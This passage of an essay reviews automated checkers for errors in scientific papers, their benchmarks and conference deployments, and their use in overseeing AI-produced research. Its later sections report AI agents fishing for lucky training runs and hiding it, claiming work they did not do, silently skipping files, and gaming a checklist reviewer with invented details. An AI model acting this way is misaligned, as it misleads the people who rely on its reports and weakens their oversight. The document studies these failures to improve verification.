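To isolate this effect, researchers need to give the same models the same task with both kinds of error. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) did this in *SciCoQA* for the related problem of finding places where a paper's description of its method conflicts with its code. They collected 92 real discrepancies from users' reports and attempts to reproduce published results, and had GPT-5 create another 543 by altering code. GPT-5 found 70.0% of the artificial discrepancies, but none of the 22 models tested, including GPT-5, found more than 46.7% of the real ones.

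That leaves a gap of at least 23 points for GPT-5, but the fact that real errors had escaped notice doesn't explain all of it. GPT-5 had written the artificial discrepancies, which may have made them easier for it to find. The two sets also contained different mixes of discrepancies. Important steps that appeared in the code but not in the paper were the hardest to find. They made up half of the cases from reproduction attempts, whereas 78% of the artificial discrepancies were direct conflicts between paper and code.

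Models that did well on the artificial discrepancies also tended to do well on the real ones, with a correlation of 0.94 across the 22 models. Planted errors can therefore be a good way to compare checkers even if they overstate how many real errors each would catch.

Scores on the real discrepancies have also risen since. *Dude* (2026) reports a recall of 64.1% (59 of the 92 real cases) for GPT-5.5 alone and 82.6% (76 cases) for a system in which several copies of the model look for discrepancies and discuss them. The improvement over 46.7% may not be entirely due to the newer model, because the two set-ups probably differed. GPT-5.5's reported precision of 93.7% implies that it raised only 63 flags in total, whereas GPT-5 averaged 4.6 per paper in the original test.

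### Why precision is hard to measure

Lists of documented errors are incomplete, so they work better for measuring recall than precision. A retraction notice or a review usually describes one or two errors, but the paper may contain others. If a checker flags one of these undocumented errors, the benchmark counts it as a false positive.

Scoring a checker against a short list of known errors can greatly lower its measured precision. SPOT lists an average of 1.1 errors per paper. Bianchi and colleagues' GPT-5 checker raised 4.66 flags per machine-learning paper, and 83% of the flags they examined were real mistakes. Against a list as short as SPOT's, its precision could not have exceeded 24%, even if it had found every listed error. o3 raised 3.8 flags per paper on SPOT, so its precision there could not have exceeded about 29%.

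Still, most of o3's flags were probably wrong. Son and colleagues asked specialists in mathematics and materials science to examine flags from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro that did not match the list. They found only one real error, a surface area given in square centimetres per gram instead of square metres per gram. One of o3's flags wrongly reported a contradiction between a paper's recommended acid concentration, 0.006 to 0.016 M, and the 0.2 M used in its experiments. The lower range was the concentration in the final mixture, and 0.2 M was the concentration before mixing. The specialists looked at only a few papers, so unlisted errors may be more common than this suggests.

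Baumgärtner and Gurevych got a different result for discrepancies between papers and their code. In 20 papers, they checked by hand the flags that matched nothing on their list of discrepancies. Of these supposedly false flags, 94.1% were correct for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 85.7% for GPT-5 and 67.0% for GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller model.

Some benchmarks directly penalise reporting unlisted errors. Li, Tang and colleagues multiply a model's score by a factor that shrinks as the model reports more errors unrelated to the listed one. Under their formula, a checker that finds the listed error and four others loses 85% of its score, even if all four are real. A checker designed for such a benchmark would do best to report very few errors, whereas an author looking for mistakes would want a fuller list.

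A better method is to check the unmatched flags and add the correct ones to the list. Baumgärtner and Gurevych did this for the 20 papers, leaving out minor discrepancies, and the list grew to 129. GPT-5 had a precision of 88.0% and a recall of 51.2% against the expanded list. The recall is probably still an overestimate, because the list omits any discrepancy that both the models and the people missed.

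## What happened when conferences, journals and authors used checkers

People have run checkers on far more papers in real use than in any benchmark. Two before-and-after comparisons found fewer errors in papers once checking became common, but neither proves that checkers caused the drop. Most of the other evidence is users' opinions, and users can like a tool without knowing how many of the errors it flags are real.

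### Fifty thousand reports on PubPeer

In August 2016 Chris Hartgerink, a doctoral student at Tilburg University and co-author of the large statcheck audit, began posting statcheck's results on PubPeer. Retraction Watch's *Here's why more than 50,000 psychology studies are about to have PubPeer* reported totals of more than 50,000 papers and just under 700,000 results. Every paper got an entry, even if statcheck had found nothing wrong with it. Hartgerink told the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP that he wanted the project to benefit psychology immediately.

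Nobody checked the flags before they were posted on PubPeer. Statcheck flagged 9.7% of results in the earlier audit, and at that rate it would have flagged about 68,000 of the 700,000 results. If those flags were wrong as often as the ones in the hand-checked sample of 49 papers, between 13,000 and 27,000 were false, depending on whether "p = .000" counts as an error. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but even a fraction of that many false flags would affect many authors.

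The German Psychological Society objected that a public report damaged an author's reputation as soon as it appeared, and that nobody could withdraw it from PubPeer even if the report turned out to be wrong. Hartgerink (2016) replied that authors could comment on their reports, though only after these had appeared. He also cited a case in which a report led authors to discover that they had printed the wrong degrees of freedom and made a typing error. One of them called it a "great service".

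That case shows that some authors acted on the reports, but not how many. Authors whose papers were wrongly flagged had to check the flagged results themselves and then explain what they found in public, on a site that many readers associate with misconduct.

### Journals that adopted statcheck

A journal can run statcheck before publication, when an author can still correct the paper. The publisher PsychOpen has done this with accepted articles since 2017 and asks authors to fix any inconsistencies. If statcheck flags a result by mistake, the author explains why, and the flag is not made public.

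The best evidence that using checkers changes papers comes from *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (Nuijten and Wicherts, 2024). Nuijten and Wicherts compared two journals that had adopted statcheck, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, with two similar journals that had not. The comparison covered more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 test results from before and after the change. Inconsistent p-values and decision errors both declined "considerably" more steeply in the journals that used statcheck.

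The control journals matter because psychologists everywhere were hearing about reporting errors at the time, partly because of PubPeer. In a before-and-after comparison alone, any improvement caused by this publicity would have looked like an effect of statcheck. Nuijten and Wicherts also registered their analysis in advance, which is reassuring because Nuijten helped develop the program.

But the journals chose whether to adopt statcheck. A journal that adopts it may also tighten other rules in the same period or attract more careful authors, and either would make its errors fall faster. With only two journals in each group, it is hard to separate statcheck's effect from anything else happening there.

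Using statcheck to measure its own effect may also overstate the improvement. An author can remove a flag by correcting the number, but also by adding the word "one-tailed" or by putting an effect size between the test statistic and the p-value, which makes the result unreadable to the program. Some of the decline may also be false flags that disappeared because authors learned to report corrected p-values in a way the program accepts. Checking a sample of articles by hand, including the results that statcheck can't read, would show how much of the decline was real. Correcting the number is the easiest way to remove a flag, so I expect corrections to account for most of the decline.

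### The NeurIPS 2024 checklist assistant

NeurIPS asks authors to complete a 15-question checklist about their paper and justify each answer. In 2024 it offered them a language model that read the paper and checklist and commented on each answer. The model checked compliance with the conference's standards rather than internal consistency, but the organisers recorded both what authors thought of the comments and what they did with them.

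Authors made 234 submissions to the assistant, and 78 people answered a survey afterwards. According to NeurIPS (2024), more than 70% found it useful, and more than 70% said they would change their paper. They had been more enthusiastic before they tried it. Of the 52 who described problems, 20 complained of inaccuracy and 14 said it was too strict.

In 40 cases authors submitted the same paper twice, which let the organisers compare the versions. In 39 pairs the authors had rewritten the justification for at least one checklist answer, and in 22 they had changed an answer. The organisers don't claim that the assistant caused these changes, since people finishing a paper before a deadline revise it anyway. A longer justification on the checklist also doesn't necessarily mean a better paper.

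The most useful result came when the organisers tried to cheat the assistant. They had GPT-4o revise the justifications over three rounds, using the assistant's comments but leaving the paper unchanged. Scores improved on 14 of the 15 questions. Among other things, GPT-4o made up a description of the hardware and added a placeholder link to the code, and the assistant accepted both. Authors gain nothing by fooling a program that only gives them private advice, but if it helped decide which papers to accept, they would have a reason to try and could use its comments to do it.

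### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

The following year, AAAI, another large AI conference, used GPT-5 to review all 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting, alongside the human reviewers. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, compared with under $0.50 for the GPT-5 checker in the machine-learning audit. The AI reviews were clearly labelled, gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

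GPT-5 went through each paper in five stages, covering its argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. In the correctness stage, which comes closest to consistency checking, the model had to verify equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables, and could run Python code to do so. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Early trials with only the PDF had produced mistaken criticisms because the model misread equations and tables, so the organisers also supplied a text version made by a separate program.

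The survey afterwards drew 5,834 responses, of which 2,009 concerned an AI review. Respondents agreed or disagreed with statements on a scale from −2 to 2:

| Statement about the review | AI reviews compared with human ones |
|---|---|
| Accurately identified technical errors | 0.67 higher |
| Raised points the respondent had not considered | 0.61 higher |
| Overemphasised minor issues | 0.38 higher |
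| Made technical errors itself | 0.22 higher |

The first and last rows are compatible because a reviewer who raises more technical points can be both right and wrong more often. The respondents chose to take part, and their answers cover at most 9% of the AI reviews.

The AI reviews seem to have changed few committee members' minds. Of the members who responded to the survey, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, but only 13.8% said it changed their evaluation of the paper. The concerns may have been real but minor, or the members may have had no time to verify them, and the survey results are not enough to tell which.

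Biswas and colleagues checked the 1,356 references in 100 of the AI reviews and found one mistake, a real paper credited to the wrong venue. They don't report how many of the criticisms were wrong, so the precision of the largest deployment of an AI reviewer so far is unknown. They also don't compare the submitted papers with the final versions to see what authors corrected.

They measured recall separately by planting 783 errors in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. The system caught 63.9% of them, while a single prompt to review the paper caught 42.9%. For correctness errors, the figures were 76.4% and 61.1%. The finished reviews left out some errors that the system had found. Its significance stage caught 53.2% of the errors planted for it, but the reviews mentioned only 44.8%.

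### Google's tools for authors

Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which did well on documented errors in proofs, has had its main use as a private check before submission. Google offered it to authors at STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, in November 2025 and at ICML in January 2026. Reviewers never saw the results. The two trials covered more than 4,700 submissions, and Jayaram and colleagues report what authors said about them:

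| Authors' answers | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| It found gaps in the theory that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| They ran new experiments because of it | – | 31% |

Nearly everyone at STOC wanted to use the tool again, although more than 40% did not rate its feedback as even mostly factual. This makes sense for authors, who know their papers well enough to dismiss a false flag quickly and gain a great deal from a correct one. One author described "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months", which took seven or eight new pages to fix. A reviewer who has never seen the proof would need much longer to work out which flags are false.

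Users often complained that the tool disputed correct proofs. It also got dates wrong and misread PDFs. Jayaram and colleagues say they have dealt with the date and PDF problems but are still working on the reasoning errors. NeurIPS (2026) offered its authors a later version with better search tools, meant to reduce invented facts.

The ICML survey figures need some caution because two published accounts of them differ. The table's source reports that 90.7% of 733 respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, gives 73.3% of 869. The 733 respondents can't simply be a subset of the 869, because at least 665 of the 733 found the feedback helpful, compared with at most 637 of the 869. Either one of the figures is wrong, or different answers were counted as "mostly helpful" in the two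 accounts.

The retrospective also gives a different base for the last two rows of the table. It reports the 35.4% as a share of authors whose papers contained theory and the 31% as a share of those with experimental results. The later paper describes both as shares of all ICML respondents, which makes the tool's effect look more widespread than it was. All of these figures come from authors' own reports, and nobody compared the drafts with the submitted papers.

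On 14 October 2026 Google opened a successor, Deep Review, to the public. *Google opens Deep Review AI tool to help researchers catch manuscript errors* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the trials had by then covered more than 15,000 manuscripts. A review takes 10 to 20 minutes, and each comment is attached to the passage it concerns. Users get two free reviews a week, according to *No. 030* (Torres, 2026). An early assessment, *A review of Google’s AI paper checker* (Byrnes, 2026), called the tool "impressive, flawed, and historic".

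When ICLR offered authors the Paper Assistant Tool, it guaranteed the full amount of computing only to those who submitted early, and warned that papers sent in the last day or two might get less. Much of the tool's recall comes from extra computing, so it could miss more errors in rushed papers, which probably need the check most.

Among other tools for authors, Metacheck can run a paper's code and compare the output with the text, and *PaperDoctor* rebuilds and reruns the experiments that matter most to a paper's claims, as far as its computing budget allows. Both could catch a wrong number even if the paper repeats it consistently.

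### Mathematics papers before and after August 2026

If many authors now check their drafts privately, new papers should contain fewer errors that a checker can find. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes some evidence of this in mathematics in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He and four colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from arXiv papers and search for counterexamples, cases in which a theorem is false. This is a search for mathematical errors rather than a consistency check.

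| Worst problem reported | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Wording that is literally false but clear in intent | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The last row compares 39 older papers that had a major error with two newer ones. At the old rate, about eight of the 137 newer papers would have had a major error, and the chance of seeing two or fewer would be about 1%. The rise in papers with no reported problem is much too large to be due to chance.

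Gehrunger thinks that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found, and says colleagues tell him they do this. He also suggests that some of the newer papers are partly AI-generated, and that models may be worse at spotting errors in AI-written arguments. A different mix of subjects in the two periods could also contribute.

Even if private checks explain the whole change, the true error rate probably fell by less than the drop in the table. Authors who check a draft with one language model remove the errors that such models can find, so a disproportionate share of the remaining errors are ones that another model would also miss. The comparison of psychology journals had the same weakness, since statcheck both prompted the corrections and counted the remaining errors.

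### Public audits and the work of verifying flags

A public audit of astrophysics, posted on X in November 2026, claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had identified 872 major errors in published papers. According to the post, the audit indexed about 150,000 papers and checked 50,000 of them. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) explains that most of those 50,000 got only a quick screening for problems such as plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, which found very little. The 872 errors came from 659 papers that the model examined in detail, 200 of which were chosen because they were highly cited.

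Durrett, a computer scientist, passed on an analysis by Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, who looked at a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first error on the list was a paper's statement that its simulations matched observations of galaxies. Torrey thought the statement was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and so not an error. He added that the audit's proposed correction relied on one calibration method that astronomers generally avoid. Durrett concludes that many of the 872 errors are the AI's own and that the project ended up "spending human time fixing AI's errors, not the other way around". Torrey checked too few claims to show what share of the flags were false, but the people who published the list should have established that before publishing it.

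In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own areas of mathematics. It flagged a mistake in five papers, and he confirmed all five himself. Five flags are too few to establish high precision, since a checker whose flags were right only 60% of the time would still get all five right about 8% of the time.

The two efforts differed in who verified the flags, when they did it, and how hard it was. Castillo-Ramirez notes that if someone says a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, he can confirm it in minutes. Whether a simulation "matches" observations is a matter of judgement, and it took a specialist to settle. Most numerical inconsistencies are closer to the lemma error in how easily they can be verified.

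A confirmed error may still go uncorrected. One of the five was in a paper of Castillo-Ramirez's own, and his co-author had pointed out the same mistake a few months earlier. He says that journals rarely publish corrections and that specialists often know about errors that nobody has written down. He would like each paper to have a public record of reported errors, showing whether anyone has confirmed them and whether the authors have fixed them. It would also address part of the German psychologists' complaint about PubPeer, because people could mark mistaken reports as false.

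Private checks keep false flags from becoming public, but readers can't tell whether an author ran a check or which flags the author ignored. Jayaram and colleagues warn that if authors use AI to remove the obvious faults, weak papers will look stronger and reviewers will have to work harder to recognise them.

Publishers are now moving such tools from authors to editors. Times Higher Education's *Google DeepMind and Springer Nature to create AI peer review tool* (2026) reported in October that the two companies were developing one to cope with growing numbers of submissions. An editor will not know the paper as well as its author does, and will have to ask the author or a reviewer which of the tool's flags are real errors.

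## Whether consistency checks could help oversee AI-produced research

An editor who doubts a number in a paper can usually ask the author. If an AI system ran the experiments and wrote the paper, there may be nobody who remembers doing the work. A consistency check needs only the paper, so people could apply it to AI-produced research as easily as to any other research. How much it would find depends on the kind of error.

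### What each failure leaves in the paper

Suppose an AI system produced the invented paper about exam questions, in which a new method answered 71.4% of 1,000 questions correctly and the baseline answered 65.0%.

The simplest failure is a copying error, such as a result given as 71.4% in the table and 74.1% in the abstract. A checker can find this error by comparing the two numbers.

Consistency checks usually can't detect a flawed analysis that the system reports accurately. Suppose the system had already used 300 of the 1,000 questions to tune the method. The measured score would overstate how well the method works, but the abstract, table and text could all report that score correctly. Occasionally a flaw like this shows up in the arithmetic. In the study of premature births, the scores were possible only if the test data included artificial cases. That flaw could be detected because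 the paper gave several precise scores and the flaw had changed the number of cases.

A consistency check can catch an invented result only if its numbers break some rule. On a test with 1,000 questions, each worth 0.1 percentage points, a check would flag an invented accuracy of 71.43% as impossible but would not flag 71.4%.

Overstated results are harder to catch because the numbers can be real. Suppose a new method is no better than the baseline, and its score varies by about 1.5 points between runs by chance. On average, the best of ten runs will score about 2.3 points above the method's true level. A paper that reports only that run contains a real score and no contradiction. If it also describes the score as an average of ten runs, that statement is false, but proving it false requires the records of the other nine runs.

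### One system writing every part

Many inconsistencies arise because people write the parts of a paper at different times. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI agents by having each write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, is a clear example. The abstract reports nine agents and 135 submissions. The description of the experiment also gives nine agents but names only seven, and the analysis of running times refers to 105 submissions, the number seven agents would have produced. One passage calls GPT-5.6 Sol the only agent with papers that passed the integrity check, but the results table shows three such agents. The 27 authors probably added two agents late and did not update some passages. A consistency checker could have found all of these conflicts.

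An AI system that writes the whole paper can avoid such slips by printing each number from one stored value. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who analysed the papers from this test, found that agents often define a number once in the LaTeX file, under a short name, and use that name wherever the number should appear. But if the value comes from the wrong experiment, every mention is wrong in the same way. In a team of people, someone who remembered a different result might have put it in the abstract, and the contradiction would have given readers a clue to the error.

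This is a reason to expect AI systems to make fewer slips, but it doesn't show that they do. An agent that revises its paper many times could corrupt it, as models did in the editing experiment by Laban and colleagues.

Consistency checks make it harder to invent results. Suppose someone makes up ten unrelated means, each printed to two decimals and supposedly based on whole-number answers from 28 people. The chance that all ten pass the GRIM test is about three in a million. Each additional statistic adds another condition the false report must meet. However, an AI system with information about which checks its paper must pass can satisfy them without correcting the result.

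### What studies of AI-produced papers found

For Lee and colleagues, ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers and set conditions that a good one would have to meet. GPT-6 Astra then judged each AI-written paper together with its code, logs and other files. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check:

| Problem | Papers |
|---|---|
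| The paper and its code did not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claimed work that the agent had not done | 68 |
| The code contained typed-in results presented as computed | 2 |

A paper could have several of these problems, and a single failed item failed the whole check. A looser standard would not have changed the result much. If meeting 90% of the items had been enough, 104 papers would still have failed.

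The choice of judge matters more. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it passed 12, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Both judges ranked the agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and the open-weight developers in the same order, so the comparison between developers is more reliable than the number of failures.

Few of the reported problems would be visible in the paper alone. In one case, the paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320. In another, it reported ten repeat runs, but the agent had done nine. A consistency check could catch the false 400 only if the paper also gave the true number somewhere.

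Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe overstatement that is even harder to see. Their organisation, Epoch AI, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither model had seen. Neither came close. Both then repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that they would get a good score by chance. The transcripts show that both models recognised that this would inflate their results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

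In its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only briefly, and for only some of the metrics. GPT-5.6 Sol left them out. Both write-ups described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". A checker that compares a paper's statements with one another would find little wrong with papers like these.

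In another study the agents were more candid, but the research was still poor. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The original papers' authors reviewed the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both.

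Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. The agents had dropped their more marketable claims when the experiments failed. The main faults were in the reasoning and the choice of data. One agent tested a few signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would work. A consistency check could miss this error because every number in the argument could be correct and consistent.

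None of these studies ran the same consistency checker on AI-written and human-written papers, so they do not show which kind contains more contradictions. A fair comparison would need papers on similar subjects and a count of errors per reported number. Suitable AI-written papers may already exist. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) describes a project that generated 1,000 economics papers with AI between January and April 2026. By September, the project team had scanned all of them with automated checkers but had not finished analysing the results.

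### What logs and code add

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much an auditor gains by seeing more than the paper. They checked two systems that can take a project from idea to finished paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults: choosing easy test sets, using test data during training, misusing metrics, and reporting only the experiments that went well.

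The researchers invented a task so that neither system could have been exposed to it before. In this task, a hidden rule accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes. Inventing the task also let them build in ways to detect cheating. In one experiment, they reversed 20% of the test labels at random. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80%, so a much higher score would show that the system had used the test labels, which neither system did.

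Both systems did select results, though, using test scores to help choose which experiments to report. They favoured experiments that did well on the test data even if they had done badly on the training data. Both also sometimes created their own datasets, or used only part of the data supplied, without mentioning it in the paper. An omission like this doesn't conflict with anything else in the text.

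A language model then tried to tell which papers had faults. With only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing if half the papers were faulty. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. Newer models would probably do better than these 2025 models under both conditions, but a model given only the paper still couldn't judge an experiment that the paper leaves out.

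A model that has the code may still overlook the problem. In the tests by Baumgärtner and Gurevych, no model at first found half of the real discrepancies between papers and their code, although a later system found most of them. They argue that for verification a missed discrepancy does more damage than a false flag, because a person can dismiss the false flag but has no reason to look again at something the checker passed. Models also did worse on recent papers that they could not have seen in training, and an auditor of AI-produced research would always be working with such papers.

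Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the full logs and code of any study that an AI system carried out on its own. Asking for these records may not be enough, since Lee and colleagues told their agents which records to supply and 128 of the 135 submissions still had missing or inadequate ones. A journal could reject such submissions automatically, before anyone spent time on their contents.

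### Tracing each number to a logged result

With the logs available, a checker can compare every number in the paper with the output of the experiment it supposedly describes. This is a stronger test than comparing the abstract with the table, because it can catch numbers from the wrong experiment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found cases of a standard deviation reported as an average, a baseline's score as the new method's, and the result of one run as the mean of three.

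Searching an agent's files for a number rarely shows where the number came from, because an agent produces thousands of numbers and most short ones appear somewhere in the files. In one paper, a result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, and the entry with the most similar description was a setting rather than a result.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around each number. It uses ordinary code and no language model:

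1. It extracts each number that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, along with the nearby words or the table's row and column labels.
2. It lists the numbers in the agent's result files with their labels. It ignores the agent's own prose, because repeating a number is not evidence that an experiment produced it.
3. It finds the entries that round to the printed number.
4. It scores how well the words around the printed number match the label of each entry, and keeps the best score.
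5. It repeats the search for ten slightly different numbers, called decoys. For 0.8749 these range from 0.8739 to 0.8759.

The score in the fourth step is

shared words / √(words in either × words around the printed number).

For example, if the text around the number has eight words, the label has six, and four appear in both, there are ten different words in total and the score is 4 / √(10 × 8) = 0.45. The checker certifies a number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's score. In one paper, a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits matched an entry of 0.87487 labelled with the same words. The checker certified it because its score was 0.38, higher than any decoy's score.

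The decoys protect against coincidence. If a false number happens to occur near a plausible label, its neighbours may well do so too. The checker certified 18.9% of a set of deliberately wrong numbers without the decoys and 1.3% with them.

To test the checker, people traced a sample of numbers by hand without knowing its verdicts. The following table covers the 129 numbers that were not used to tune any of the methods. It includes Claude Opus 5.5, which received the same labelling instructions as the people, along with the three best-matching entries for each number.

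| Method | Accepted, of 94 traceable numbers | Accepted, of 35 untraceable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere in the files | 94 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 | 11 |
| Checker | 51 | 6 |
| Checker and Claude Opus 5.5 both accept | 51 | 1 |

The checker and the model work well together, since only one of the 52 numbers that both accepted was untraceable. The checker alone certifies too few numbers to pass a whole paper. The sample deliberately included many numbers it had certified, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that in general it certifies only about a third of traceable numbers. More than half of the numbers it does not certify are traceable, so treating them all as errors would produce more false accusations than correct ones.

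On 99 of the papers from *Into the Unknown*, the checker certified 76% of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra and 63% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5 is the odd case because the checker certified only 14% of its numbers, yet the judge, GPT-6 Astra, rated the integrity of Claude's papers almost as highly as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's. For each paper, only two or three of the judge's items were about traceable numbers, and those concerned the headline results. The headline results may be sound and the other numbers poorly recorded, but nobody has checked enough of Claude's numbers by hand to be sure.

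Another 33 of the 135 papers went unchecked, mostly because their files were too large or the search took too long. The checker also skips whole numbers, which are too common to trace, so it would miss both the 400 rounds of training and the ten repeat runs.

A reported number can be traced to the logs and still be unfair. The AI system under review might report only the best of ten runs, or the score of a method that it tuned on the test questions. To catch those faults, someone has to examine the runs that the paper doesn't mention. Agreement between the paper and the logs also proves little if the system can edit the logs, so the software that runs the experiments would have to record the results somewhere the system can't change them.

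### Letting the research system check itself

A research system could run these checks before it hands over a paper. It already has the code and the logs, the checks take little compute, and it can repeat them after every edit. The best systems in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* caught most planted numerical errors, so a self-audit should remove many mistakes before a person sees the paper. One of the agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues did something similar without a special tool. When a repeat of its experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

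Checks written in ordinary code also leave a record that people can audit. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) argues that AI is most credible as a verifier when it leaves evidence that people can inspect.

A checker can miss an error by making the same mistake as the writer. Lee and colleagues describe an agent running on Claude Fable 5 that planned to test four families of methods at two sizes. Its launch program left out the four tests at the smaller size. The agent then wrote a second program to confirm that everything had run, but took the list of expected experiments from the first program. The second program reported 41 of 41 runs complete. Comparing the results with the original plan would have revealed the missing tests.

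Lee and colleagues read the working records behind 64 of the papers. In 58 of them, they found that the agent had accepted weak checks as proof that it had met a requirement, or had accepted results despite evidence against them.

A self-audit can also report checks that never took place. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents, and compared their reports with records of which files they had opened. In two thirds of the runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those, or roughly half of all runs, it did not tell the user. Agents in these undisclosed cases missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they opened every file. Ordinary software can prevent this by passing each file or table to the model in turn and keeping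 its own list of what the model has received.

Using a different model as the checker should help catch errors that the model that produced the research would miss. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had two models judge the same 30 papers, each model agreed with its own earlier verdicts on at least 93% of the items, but the two agreed with each other on only 82%. Rerunning one model would have made its verdicts look more certain than they were. Disagreement doesn't show which judge is right, and a weak second model may add little. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite Song's finding that a reviewer's ability matters as much as its independence.

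Some designers already separate producing research from checking it. *VeriLoop* (2026) combines fixed tests of the evidence with an audit by a different model. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which compares three AI-assisted projects in economic theory, recommends using separate systems to write and check proofs, and rewarding the checker for finding counterexamples. The project that produced the most finished-looking document had done the least checking. Three projects are too few to establish a pattern, but a neat paper with matching numbers has not necessarily been well tested.

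Feedback also has to change the research itself. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents received AI reviews that raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but kept the weak data and methods. These revisions improved how accurately the papers described what they had shown, but did not improve the underlying research.

### The work in one month of arXiv papers

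Suppose outsiders ran the checks instead, using the GPT-5 checker of Bianchi and colleagues on all 42,152 papers submitted to arXiv in October 2026. This would cost about $21,000 at 50 cents per paper, the upper end of the cost in Bianchi and colleagues' audit.

Reading the results would cost far more. At 4.66 flags per paper, the checks would produce about 196,000 flags. If a person needed ten minutes for each, reading them all would take 33,000 hours, or a month's work for about 200 people, and cost $1.6 million at $50 an hour. About a sixth of that time, some 5,500 hours, would be spent on false flags.

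Two of these figures are weak. The 4.66 comes from machine-learning papers, and papers in other fields may produce more or fewer flags. The ten minutes is an assumption. Comparing a percentage in the abstract with one in a table might take two minutes, while checking a disputed proof could take a specialist all day.

There are several ways to reduce the load:

| Flags that people read | Flags | Hours at ten minutes each |
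|---|---|---|
| All of them | 196,000 | 33,000 |
| All flags in papers with at least one substantive flag | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Substantive flags only | 17,000 | 2,900 |
| Flags about tables and figures only | 18,000 | 3,000 |
| All flags in a random sample of 1,000 papers | 4,700 | 780 |

The second row assumes that 27% of the papers have a flag that the checker marks as substantive, as in the audit, and that these papers average 5.3 flags, as in the sample that people checked. The third row also assumes that the checker marks false flags as substantive as often as real ones.

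Reading only the flags marked substantive saves more than 90% of the work, but it depends on how well the checker separates substantive errors from minor ones. GPT-5 marked as substantive only 62 of the 86 mistakes that the human reviewers considered substantive, so people who read only those flags would have missed 28% of them, in addition to the mistakes it never flagged.

Reading only the flags about tables and figures comes closest to a consistency check, though it would leave out contradictions that the checker filed under text or mathematics. It would also miss many contradictions that involve figures, because the models tested so far overlook most of them. Checking a random sample takes the least work and would give a good estimate of how common errors are, but it would not identify errors in the other 41,152 papers.

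Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott used economics papers with known errors to test whether a checker could decide which papers need no human attention. Early in 2025, the best models found about 30% of the errors. In July 2026, one model found 99% of the errors in papers with a single error, and the lowest cost of finding half the errors had fallen to about one-ninetieth within a year. But the models found a smaller share when a paper contained more than one error, and their stated confidence was too unreliable to show when a person could skip a paper.

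The total also depends on who reads the flags. If authors checked their own papers, each would spend about 47 minutes on average and would recognise many false flags immediately. For an AI-produced paper with no such author, linking each number to its log entry could partly replace that knowledge. The links wouldn't help with a disputed proof, but a person could settle many numerical flags by opening the entry and reading the value. If that cut the time to two minutes per flag, the 18,000 flags about tables and figures would take about 600 hours, or a month's work for four people.
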